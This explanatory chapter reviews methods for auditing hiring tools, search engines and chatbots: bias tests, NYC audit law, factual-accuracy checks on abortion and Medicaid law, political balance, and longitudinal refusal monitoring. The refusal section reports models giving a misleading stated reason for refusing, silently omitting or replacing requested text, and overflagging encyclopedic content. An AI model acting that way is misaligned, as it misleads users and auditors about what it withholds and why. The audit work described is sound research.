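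An employer therefore can't learn from these studies whether its own tool favours anyone. The employer would need to test the model it uses, with its own prompt and the kind of applications it receives. Published audits also tend to lag behind the models in use. Keita and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026, but the OpenAI models it covers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2023 and 2024.

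### Combinations of traits

Comparing men with women and then Black with White applicants can miss what happens to Black men or Black women, so an intersectional comparison looks at combinations of race and gender. Suppose a tool calls back 10% of White men, 12% of White women, 8% of Black men and 14% of Black women. The average is 11% for both races, so an audit of race alone would find no difference, although the tool treats Black men worse than White men and Black women better than White women. Wilson and Caliskan found that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of their tests, and An and colleagues' results for Black men also differed from those for other groups.

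The number of versions is the product of the number of categories for each trait. Keita and colleagues used two genders and six groups, which made 12 versions of each résumé and 29,808 in all. With five models, two roles and five requests for each combination, the design required 1,490,400 queries. Adding three age bands would have tripled the number of queries.

The difference between two gaps is also harder to measure precisely than a single gap. To see whether the race gap differs between men and women, the researcher subtracts one gap from the other. If the total number of independent queries stays the same, each of the four groups accounts for only a quarter of the answers, and the margin of error on the difference between the gaps is twice that on the overall race gap. Measuring the difference as precisely as the overall gap takes four times as many queries.

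Testing more combinations also raises the chance of a false alarm. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary comparisons for each role. At the usual 5% threshold, about 28 of these would look significant by chance even if no model treated anyone differently, so they corrected for the number of tests.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés representing six combinations of race and gender against résumés with no name, and its results show another way an audit can mislead. Some of the gaps look very large when expressed as Cohen's *d*, the difference in average score divided by the spread of scores within a group. If a model gives nearly the same score every time, that spread is tiny, so even a small difference produces a large *d*. A one-point difference gives a *d* of 0.2 when the spread is 5 points and a *d* of 2 when it is half a point, although the applicant loses one point either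 way. Auditors should therefore report the difference in points as well.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to publish an independent bias audit no more than a year old. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The ratios compare outcomes across groups, so they do not show whether a tool would treat the same applicant differently under another name.

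Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024. The city kept no public collection of audits, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

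In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But an audit that compares many groups has many chances to produce a low ratio. When the researchers separately counted each breakdown by race, by sex, and by both, only 23% of the breakdowns contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

Missing data make even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *a* known members applied, *s* of them succeeded and *x* applicants are unknown, then

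*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

If 50 applicants of unknown sex are added to the 100 women of whom 40 advanced, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. Against the men's 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. Under this kind of extreme assumption about the unknown applicants, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios fell below 0.8.

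Some of the audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how many came from the company that posted the audit.

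For tools that score applicants, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 18 are men. The official ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1, but the ratio for interviews is 2/18, or 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure gaps across the whole range of scores and explain the thresholds employers use.

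Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law when they wrote. The New York State Comptroller has since reviewed enforcement up to June 2025, and the city department responsible has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, and it has a commercial interest in the matter because it carried out the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

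## Comparing outputs with a standard and with earlier outputs

New York's hiring auditors compare groups of applicants, but an auditor who asks a chatbot when the polls close has no groups to compare and must check the answer against the official hours. If the chatbot gave the right hours last month and now declines to answer, the auditor can also compare the new response with the earlier one.

### Choosing a standard

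An auditor who compares outputs with a standard has to decide what a good output would look like. Four kinds of standard are common.

| Standard | An output deviates when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Factual truth | It states something false | Facts change, and some questions have no single right answer |
| Real-world proportions | It shows groups in different proportions from the population | The real proportions may themselves result from discrimination |
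| Equal shares | It gives one group more space than another | Each group's share depends on how the auditor draws up the list of groups |
| The company's stated policy | It does what the company said it would not do | The company writes the rule and may write it vaguely |

The choice of comparison matters most in audits of what Bandy calls distortion, because outputs are distorted only relative to some other picture of the world.

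### Women and men in image search

Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), used American labour statistics as their standard. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google Image results for each of 96 occupations and had three paid workers label the gender of the people in each picture. They dropped occupations for which the labels would have been unreliable, which left 45. For example, too many pictures of hairdressers also showed a client, and a search for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines.

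Compared with the labour statistics, the pictures slightly under-represented women, so an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would show about 45% women. They also exaggerated stereotypes, so mostly male occupations tended to look even more male. Either pattern can occur without the other. Suppose women make up 20% of one occupation and 80% of another. Pictures showing 10% and 90% women would exaggerate both stereotypes but keep the average at 50%. Pictures showing 15% and 75% would under-represent women in both occupations without widening the gap between them.

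According to Langston (2015), women made up 11% of the people in Google's pictures of chief executives and 27% of actual chief executives. The 11% figure is 16 percentage points below the labour statistics and 39 points below an equal share. If Google had raised it to 27%, the pictures would have matched the labour statistics but still been 23 points short of an equal share.

Metaxa and others repeated the comparison in *An Image of Society* (2021) and found little improvement. An occupation with 50% women would have 42% women in its pictures. They also found that an occupation with 22% people of colour, their share of the American workforce, would have 16% in its pictures.

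The Pew Research Center (2018) used image-recognition software to estimate the gender of people in more than 10,000 pictures from searches for 105 occupations. Valley News reported that the pictures made 57% of the occupations look more male-dominated than they were. The pictures also made occupations look less segregated by gender. According to HR Dive, one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the occupations, but predominated in only 21% of the searches.

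The two findings are compatible. Suppose women hold 90% of the posts in an occupation and make up 70% of the people in its pictures. The pictures are skewed relative to real-world proportions because women's share is 20 points too low. They are still fairer than the occupation if the standard is equal shares, because they are 20 points from an even split and the occupation is 40 points from one.

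Auditors cannot choose a standard from users' preferences alone. Kay and colleagues found that people rated image search results for a job more highly when the results matched the job's stereotype. When the researchers changed the mix of women and men in the results, people's estimates of the real proportions shifted by about 7% on average. A search engine that gives users what they like may therefore reinforce a false belief. The researchers took no position on what designers should do.

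Labour statistics are the better standard for testing a claim that a search engine misinforms people about the world, while equal shares of women and men are the better standard for a claim that it discourages women from entering a field. Auditors can report both comparisons with almost no extra work. Neither comparison shows how often ordinary searchers see skewed pictures because, as *Perceptions in Pixels* points out, these audits use narrow sets of hand-picked queries, such as the names of occupations.

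### Abortion law in three states

Factual truth looks like a simpler standard, especially when the facts are written in a statute. Encarnación and Metaxa's 2025 pilot study, *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, tested this in three American states. Alabama had a total ban, Pennsylvania allowed abortion until 24 weeks but with many restrictions, and New Jersey set no limit.

The researchers wrote six prompts inspired by questions on Reddit. Three were about waiting periods, the delays some states require between a first consultation and the procedure. The other three were about restrictions in general, in increasingly complicated wording. The researchers entered each prompt three times per state into ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, clearing the history and memory after each run, and collected 108 long answers. They also reworded four of the prompts to allow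 only 1 for yes or 0 for no, which gave another 72 answers. Their standard was the states' own legal texts and summaries by health policy and reproductive rights organisations.

| | Alabama | Pennsylvania | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers | Most | Half | Fewest |
| Incomplete long answers, out of 36 | 22 | 25 | 2 |

Answers about New Jersey were the least correct but the most complete. The state has no restrictions, so a chatbot could hardly omit any, though it could still invent them. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly said that New Jersey law required a 24-hour wait. Overall, 34% of the long answers were incorrect and 45% were incomplete.

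The consistency results depended just as much on the definition used. Alabama's yes-or-no answers were the most consistent of the three states, but none of the Alabama prompts produced consistent long answers across the three runs. This was mainly because Gemini cited different sources each time, which the researchers counted as inconsistent even when the content was the same. They defended this strict rule by arguing that people asking about abortion access should get the same sources as well as the same facts.

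One of the questions had no correct yes-or-no answer in some states. It asked whether a person had to wait to get a D&C. Doctors use this procedure for abortions and for other purposes, and a waiting period may apply only to abortions. The researchers wanted to see whether the chatbots would ask for more information. But they had also told the chatbots to answer only with 1 or 0, so a chatbot could be marked correct only by violating that instruction. An auditor who uses such trick questions should report them separately from questions about what the law is.

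### Abortion law in fifty states

The full study, which Metaxa's group presented in 2026, covered all 50 states. To grade the answers, the researchers built a dataset of the law that distinguished types of procedure, weeks of pregnancy and exceptions such as sexual assault. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that average accuracy was about 78%. Accuracy ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and was generally lower in states with more restrictions.

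This reverses the pilot's ranking, in which the state with the ban did best. The most likely reason is that the questions changed. The pilot's yes-or-no questions asked whether a restriction existed, and the obvious answer is "yes" in Alabama and "no" in New Jersey. A chatbot that always answered "yes", whatever the law, would do well in Alabama and badly in New Jersey. If the question were "Can I get an abortion?", the results would be reversed.

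The difficulty of the questions also changed. Vermont sets no limit based on the week of pregnancy, according to KFF's *Abortion in the United States Dashboard*, so a chatbot can answer questions about any week with one rule. In a state with a six-week limit and a few exceptions, the right answer depends on the week and the circumstances. New Jersey was difficult in the pilot because the questions could lead the chatbot to report a rule that didn't exist.

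Chance may have contributed too, since the pilot had only 24 yes-or-no answers for each state, from four questions repeated three times on two chatbots. An auditor can test for a tendency to answer "yes" by asking each question in both forms, such as "Is it legal?" and "Is it illegal?". If Vermont still scores much higher than North Dakota, that tendency cannot fully explain the gap.

The 50-state study also combines a standard with a comparison between groups. For each state *s*, the auditor calculates

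accuracy in *s* = correct answers about *s* / all answers about *s*

and then compares the states. Each state needs its own standard, because the same sentence can be true in Vermont and false in North Dakota, but the resulting scores are on one scale. The gap between those two states is 55 points. Reporting only the average of 78% would have hidden it, and reporting only the gap would not have shown that most answers were right. Metaxa calls the pattern a "double burden", since the people who face the most restrictions also get the least accurate information about them.

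The researchers also used national data on pregnancies by state and week to estimate how many people this could affect. Such an estimate multiplies the number of pregnant people in each situation by the error rate for that situation and adds the results. More than 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect information at any given time, according to an estimate Metaxa calls extremely conservative. It is safer to read this as the number who could be misled if they asked, since nobody knows how many pregnant people ask chatbots about the law.

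An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. As Encarnación and Metaxa note, a wrong answer in Alabama may misrepresent a legal risk, while a wrong answer in New Jersey may keep someone from care that is lawful there. Counting these two kinds of mistake separately would show which kind of harm is more common.

### When the standard is uncertain

North Dakota reinstated its total abortion ban in late 2025, according to the Guttmacher Institute. A chatbot's answer that the state banned abortion outright would have been wrong that summer but right a few months later, so auditors have to record the law in force on the day of each query. Such changes may also help explain North Dakota's low score, because old and new descriptions of the law both remain online.

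The standard can itself contain mistakes. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spent months listing every state's requirements for unemployment insurance, and researchers then used the list to score AI systems. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools against the list and found that one AI tool had identified some requirements the lawyers had missed. A simple comparison with the list would have counted those findings as errors. Auditors should therefore recheck a sample of the answers they mark wrong.

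A reference can also be accurate but contain too little information to explain an error. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked each of two recent models 153 questions about Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The questions covered three income limits in every state and the District of Columbia. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current figure in 10 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25, and both models repeated these wrong figures in a second run.

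Feng checked every wrong figure against the state's own records before arriving at those counts. Suppose a state's limit was 133% of the poverty line last year and is 138% now, and a neighbouring state's limit is now 133%. A chatbot that answers 133% for the first state may have confused the two states or given an outdated figure. If Feng had counted every wrong answer that matched another state's figure, the number of apparent mix-ups would have been three to five times higher. Auditors need only the correct figure to show that an answer is wrong, but to identify the kind of mistake they also need the other figures the chatbot might have drawn on.

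People also disagree about which facts an answer should cover. Amy Merrill of Plan C Pills, which provides information on abortion pills, told Salon that some AI tools answer as if "abortion is banned in Texas" meant that no abortion is available there in any form. She calls that factually incorrect because people in such states still receive pills by post. An auditor could accept "banned" when checking answers against the statute, but call it misleading when checking them against what people can obtain. The second standard is closer to what a pregnant person needs to know, but it is harder to apply because no official text lists what is available in practice. An audit can score answers against each standard separately.

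Some answers are not simply true or false. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, although she did not dissent. The paper applies five tests to each possible reply. An invented reason for her dissent passes two of them. A refusal to discuss the case without a citation passes four, and fails only because it leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. If an audit counts only false statements, the refusal gets a perfect score, even though the user learns nothing from it.

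### Political balance before elections

No law specifies how much attention a political party should get, so Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used several baselines, or standards for how much attention each side would be expected to get. They collected their data in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the week before the American presidential election that November.

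Their scripts sent neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 places in the United States. Each script started with a fresh browser, so earlier searches could not influence the results. The researchers collected 4,358 pages of search results and about 200 answers from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Microsoft Copilot. For search results, they counted mentions of parties and politicians in headlines and web addresses. For chatbots, they used the whole answer. They grouped the European mentions into political families, from radical left to radical right, and calculated

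over-representation = share of mentions − share in the baseline

| Baseline | What it assumes is fair | Radical right on Google, Europe | Radical right in ChatGPT, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Every family gets the same attention | Above | Above |
| 2019 election results | Attention follows past votes | 32 points above | Above |
| Opinion polls | Attention follows current support | 30 points above | Above |
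| News coverage | Attention follows the media | 17 points above | Not above |

Google mentioned the radical right more than any of the four baselines would predict, so that finding holds whichever baseline a reader considers fair. The result for ChatGPT depends on the baseline, because it gave these parties more attention than their votes or poll ratings would suggest, but no more than the news did. In every country studied except Poland, the media already gave these parties more attention than their electoral strength would predict. A chatbot that matched the media exactly would reproduce that imbalance, and whether this counts as bias depends on whether one expects a chatbot to correct the news or reflect it.

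In the United States, the results depended on what the researchers counted. Google's results mentioned the two parties about equally often. But when the researchers searched for the most important election issues, 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was still 62%. The other three search engines were more balanced.

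The researchers did not measure tone, so a headline warning against a party counted the same as one praising it. They argue that visibility affects votes regardless of tone, but their figures cannot show that Google's results favoured the radical right's views. The share of results that mentioned a party or politician ranged from 7% on Bing in Europe to 59% on Google in the United States, and the percentages for each political family describe only those results.

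The evidence on chatbots is weaker than that on search engines because there were few answers and the chatbots refused some questions. It is also old, since the paper appeared in 2026 but tested products from 2024. The results are therefore better evidence about those two elections than about the chatbots voters use now.

### How a compound standard raises the failure rate

A standard with several parts can produce a much higher failure rate than any one part alone. In May 2026 Forum AI published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

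An answer had to pass all three tests to avoid counting as a failure. If 36% of answers had a factual error and 90% failed overall, then about 54% failed only on bias or sources. When the tests are independent of each other and an answer fails them with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the overall failure rate is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

With failure rates of 36% for accuracy and an illustrative 60% each for bias and sources, the combined rate is 90%. A 90% failure rate therefore doesn't require any single fault to be nearly universal.

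The 36% depends partly on the length of the answers, because a single error makes a whole answer count as wrong. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Longer answers will therefore score worse even if each claim is just as likely to be right. The measure still makes sense for voters, who may act on the one claim that is wrong, but it should not be compared with accuracy on single questions.

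Another 2026 test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues), used a narrower standard, and the chatbots did much better. It put 2,100 factual questions to six chatbots, based on BBC stories published the same day in six regional services. The best chatbots got more than 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, and did 11% to 13% worse when they had to write their own. The headline failure rate was about nine in ten in the first test and about one in ten for the best chatbots in this one, but the tests differ in their questions, their format and, above all, what they count as a failure.

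Bias and source quality are harder to judge than factual accuracy, so a score that combines all three mixes a firm result with disputed ones. Auditors can report each part alongside the total so that readers can see the accuracy result on its own. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit of answers to election questions, lists accuracy, sourcing and gaps between languages separately in its subtitle.

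### Monitoring refusals

The two audits of occupation pictures used searches made several years apart. They show that little had improved by the second audit, but not whether the results got better and then worse again in between. A company may update its chatbot at any time, so even a few months between audits can be too long to detect such changes.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) present AI Watchman, which automatically repeats the same audit to track which subjects AI models refuse to write about. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and added 20 that censors often block on the Chinese web. For these 421 topics, they collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They saved a fixed version of each page so later edits could not affect the results, and translated the pages into Chinese.

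Every two weeks, the system sends each page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, with the words "repeat after me" before the text. It records a refusal if the model doesn't repeat the text and instead returns one of a list of known phrases or error codes. Every week, it also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. Because the models are asked only to repeat the text, the correct output is always known and never changes. This avoids the problem with North Dakota, where a new answer might reflect a new law.

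| System | Pages refused or flagged | Chinese sensitive topics refused or flagged | Pages with inconsistent results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

Refusal rates were low overall but differed widely between topics. DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics in each language, though not always the same ones. It most often refused pages about freedom of speech and liberalism in China when they were in English, and pages about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when they were in Chinese. The researchers translated the English pages instead of using the Chinese Wikipedia, which has different articles, so the difference in refusals probably comes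 from the language rather than the content.

AI Watchman also lets auditors compare the filter's decisions with OpenAI's own stated policy, a standard the company could hardly reject. Under that policy, the filter should catch extremely graphic violence but allow neutral descriptions of violence in context. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the filter's flags, even though the text came from an encyclopedia. One flagged passage described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

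OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 would refuse less often than earlier models, and Dai and colleagues consider this confirmed because the refusal rate fell from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5. But the length of the text was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Most of the fall may therefore come from fewer refusals over length rather than fewer refusals over sensitive content.

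The reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real one. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs because it was "very long, detailed, and sensitive", yet in the same data it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-5 more often avoids a request without openly refusing, for example by leaving out or replacing part of the text, and AI Watchman does not count this in its refusal rate. The fall in that rate to 1.2% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 withholds less, although it is clear evidence of fewer explicit refusals.

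### Shifts that no company announced

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI announced no policy change on abortion at that time.

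These percentages represent very few pages. GPT-5's increase came from two newly refused pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", in a category of only about ten. The monitor also sends each page only once per round, and the models do not always respond to the same page in the same way. GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds but not in others, more than the roughly 120 pages it refused in an average round.

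Dai and colleagues therefore sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times.

| Page | Explicit refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in any regular round, but it now refused the page three times out of four. If the refusal rate had always been 75%, a single query would still have had a one-in-four chance of getting an answer, but the chance of getting answers in all three earlier rounds would have been less than 2%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals on abortion probably increased. The result for the page on skilled workers makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 had simply begun refusing everything.

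The reason for the increase is much less certain. Texas was debating a bill against abortion pills at the time, and passed it on 3 September. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policy in response, but say they can only speculate. The increase could also be a side effect of an unrelated update to the model. GPT-5's refusals cited detailed medical instructions and dosages as the reason, which would fit a general rule about medical safety as well as one about abortion.

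A jump in refusals that coincides with a news event is weak evidence that the two are connected, because the monitor gives researchers many chances to find such a match. It tracks 260 refusal rates, one for each of 52 categories in each of five systems, and updates them at least every two weeks. Some will jump by chance, and researchers can usually find a news story that seems to fit. The evidence would be stronger if they had named the topic and the event in advance, or if several similar events had each come before a similar jump.

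Comparing models helps narrow down the explanation. GPT-5 did not become more restrictive about Israel when GPT-4.1 did, so OpenAI probably did not apply a policy to all its models at once. Dai and colleagues suggest that the company may have been testing a policy on one model, but a technical change to GPT-4.1 alone would look the same from outside.

Changes in the monitor can also look like changes in the model. From 15 August 2025, AI Watchman shortened any text that a model had refused because of its length and tried again, which would lower the refusal rate from that date even if the model stayed the same. The list of refusal phrases came from each model's first round, so the system could miss refusals if a model began to word them differently. Researchers can save every response in full and apply any new rule to the old responses. When they change how they query the model, they should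 run the old and new procedures side by side for at least one round, because they can't send shortened texts to a model as it was in July.

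## Collecting and analysing the responses

Because auditors can't go back to an earlier version of a chatbot, they have to make most decisions before the first query. In an invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot that small employers use to screen job applications favours men. She makes two versions of each of 400 applications, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. For each version, she asks the chatbot whether the employer should interview the applicant, and it answers yes or no.

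### Before the first query

The auditor starts by writing down her hypothesis that the chatbot answers yes at different rates for the two versions. She also writes down how many pairs she will send, what counts as a yes, how she will treat refusals and which comparison is the main one. If she decided these things after seeing the answers, she could easily end up choosing the analysis with the most striking result.

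A script then builds the prompts and checks that the two versions of each application differ only in the name and pronouns. Larger audits need more bookkeeping. In *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024), the non-governmental organisation AI Forensics describes the system it used to question Microsoft Copilot. The system turned 119 templates into 11,164 prompts for five countries and five languages. Every template has a revision date, so if someone finds a typo, the researchers can discard only the answers to the faulty version.

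With each answer, the script should save the exact prompt, the time, the location, the settings and the model version. The version can be hard to establish. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested models including one with the dated name gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and another called gpt-5.3-chat-latest, a label that the company can attach to a newer model at any time. A public interface may not name the model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes asking the logged-out version of ChatGPT which model it was, with no way to verify the answer.

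The date of each query matters because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested the same API endpoint (the address to which a script sends its requests) twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. Dai and colleagues could date the unannounced shifts in refusals only because their system had logged every round.

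The auditor shuffles the 400 pairs, sends both versions of a pair within seconds of each other, and randomises which goes first. Each query opens a new chat so that no answer can influence the next. Uberti-Bona Marin's team followed a similar plan to study shopping advice. They took 117 questions that real users had typed and sent each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini, the API of each, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI summary called an AI Overview. They reshuffled the questions before each round and opened a fresh browser for every chatbot query.

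### Measuring the noise in search results

Perfectly matched queries can still return different answers for reasons unrelated to the attribute under test. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, showed how to deal with this problem when measuring how far Google and Bing tailor results to the user. Two people who search for the same phrase may see different pages because of personalisation. They may also see different pages because the company updated its index between the two searches, its data centres hold slightly different copies of the index, or it put one of the two people in an A/B test.

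On Google, one search could also affect the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included its shops in Hawaii. This effect faded after about ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. They also ran each search on all their accounts at the same moment, through the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses.

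Because some noise remained, they measured it with a duplicate account. In each experiment, two accounts had the same profile and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. To study real people, the researchers recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Whenever one of them ran a search, a server ran it simultaneously from two fresh accounts. The researchers then calculated

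personalisation = share of results that differ between the user and a fresh account − share that differ between the two fresh accounts

After the noise was subtracted, average personalisation was 11.7% on Google and 15.8% on Bing. Without this step, the study would have counted the noise as personalisation. In further tests with invented accounts, only logging in and the computer's location had a measurable effect, while age, gender and search history had none. These findings describe search engines in 2012 and 2013, but a duplicate account is still useful for measuring noise.

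The amount of noise depends on what the auditor measures. In one test, two identical browsers received almost the same set of Google results, but in a somewhat different order. An audit of rankings therefore needs a stricter noise check than an audit of which pages appear.

In *Algorithm Auditing at a Large Scale*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) applied similar controls to eight search engines. Their automated browsers deleted all cookies and history after each query and began each search exactly on the minute. Several machines ran under the same conditions, which showed how much the results varied without any known cause.

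### Repeating queries to a chatbot

Chatbots' answers usually vary more than search engines' results because chatbots choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, cites experiments in which answers still varied at a temperature of zero, because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way providers process requests in batches.

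Repeating a query to a chatbot serves the same purpose as Hannák's duplicate account. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products in both by the number in either. When they asked ChatGPT the same question twice, the average overlap was 18%, although inconsistent product names lowered this figure somewhat. ChatGPT's lists overlapped about as much with those in Google's AI Overviews as with each other. An auditor who asked each system once would have found two very different lists and might have concluded that the systems tend to recommend different products.

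The phrasing of the chatbots' advice was more stable. First-person preferences, such as "my pick", appeared in 79% of ChatGPT's answers that named a product, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Repeat runs differed on this point for 21% of questions on ChatGPT and 15% on Gemini, so the gap between the two systems is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

If a chatbot answers yes to a particular application with probability *p*, two identical runs will disagree with probability

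2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5, so borderline applications produce the most noise. A name is also most likely to change the decision in these applications, so an auditor who removed them to get cleaner data could lose the effect she was looking for.

### Web search, location and memory

When a chatbot can search the web, its answers depend on what it finds at that moment. In the election audit by Damião and colleagues, Copilot had live web access and ChatGPT did not, so a difference between the two may come from the search rather than the language model. Auditors can make answers easier to reproduce by switching the search off, but then they are testing something other than what most people use. If they leave it on, they should save the sources each answer cites, although these are an incomplete record of what the chatbot retrieved. In the shopping audit,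 ChatGPT's API retrieved an average of 37 pages per answer and cited about three.

A platform can infer a user's location from the internet address, the language of the prompt, the browser settings or a place named in the question. For chatbots, Damião's team varied only the language, so their results can't separate the effect of being in Portugal from that of writing in Portuguese. Uberti-Bona Marin's team sent all their queries through Dutch internet addresses and left out questions that mentioned a place, since the place could conflict with the address. An auditor studying state law has to mention the state, so it is better to keep the internet address constant and change only the state in the prompt.

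According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT's memory stores a user's preferences, recurring tasks and anything the user asks it to remember. The auditor should switch this memory off before comparing two versions of an application.

Results from sessions without memory may not describe what ordinary users see. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in users' accounts. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the users' questions also went through the public interface rather than the API.

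### API or public interface

APIs are cheaper to query than public interfaces and give the researcher more control. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested whether the two give the same results. They put nine sets of test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through the API and five times through the public interface. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and their script sent no queries until all the sessions were ready.

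Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, and repeat runs agreed 2.1 points more often. The access route could also change which model scored better. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse through the interface (90.8% against 93.9%).

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the interface. Companies give their public chatbots hidden instructions, and versions of these circulate online. Adding them to the API queries made the answers about as inconsistent as those from the interface, but the typical absolute difference in accuracy between the two only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference either. The companies may be running slightly different models for the API and the interface, but outsiders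 can't check this.

An auditor can't simply correct API results to match the chat interface, because the difference between the two doesn't always go the same way. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as through the chat interface, but slightly less from ChatGPT-5. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores for how far chatbots endorse pseudo-science. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

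In the shopping audit, the two routes also cited different websites. The comparison with repeat runs shows how much of that is noise.

| Average overlap in cited websites | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, same question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, same question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Interface compared with API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

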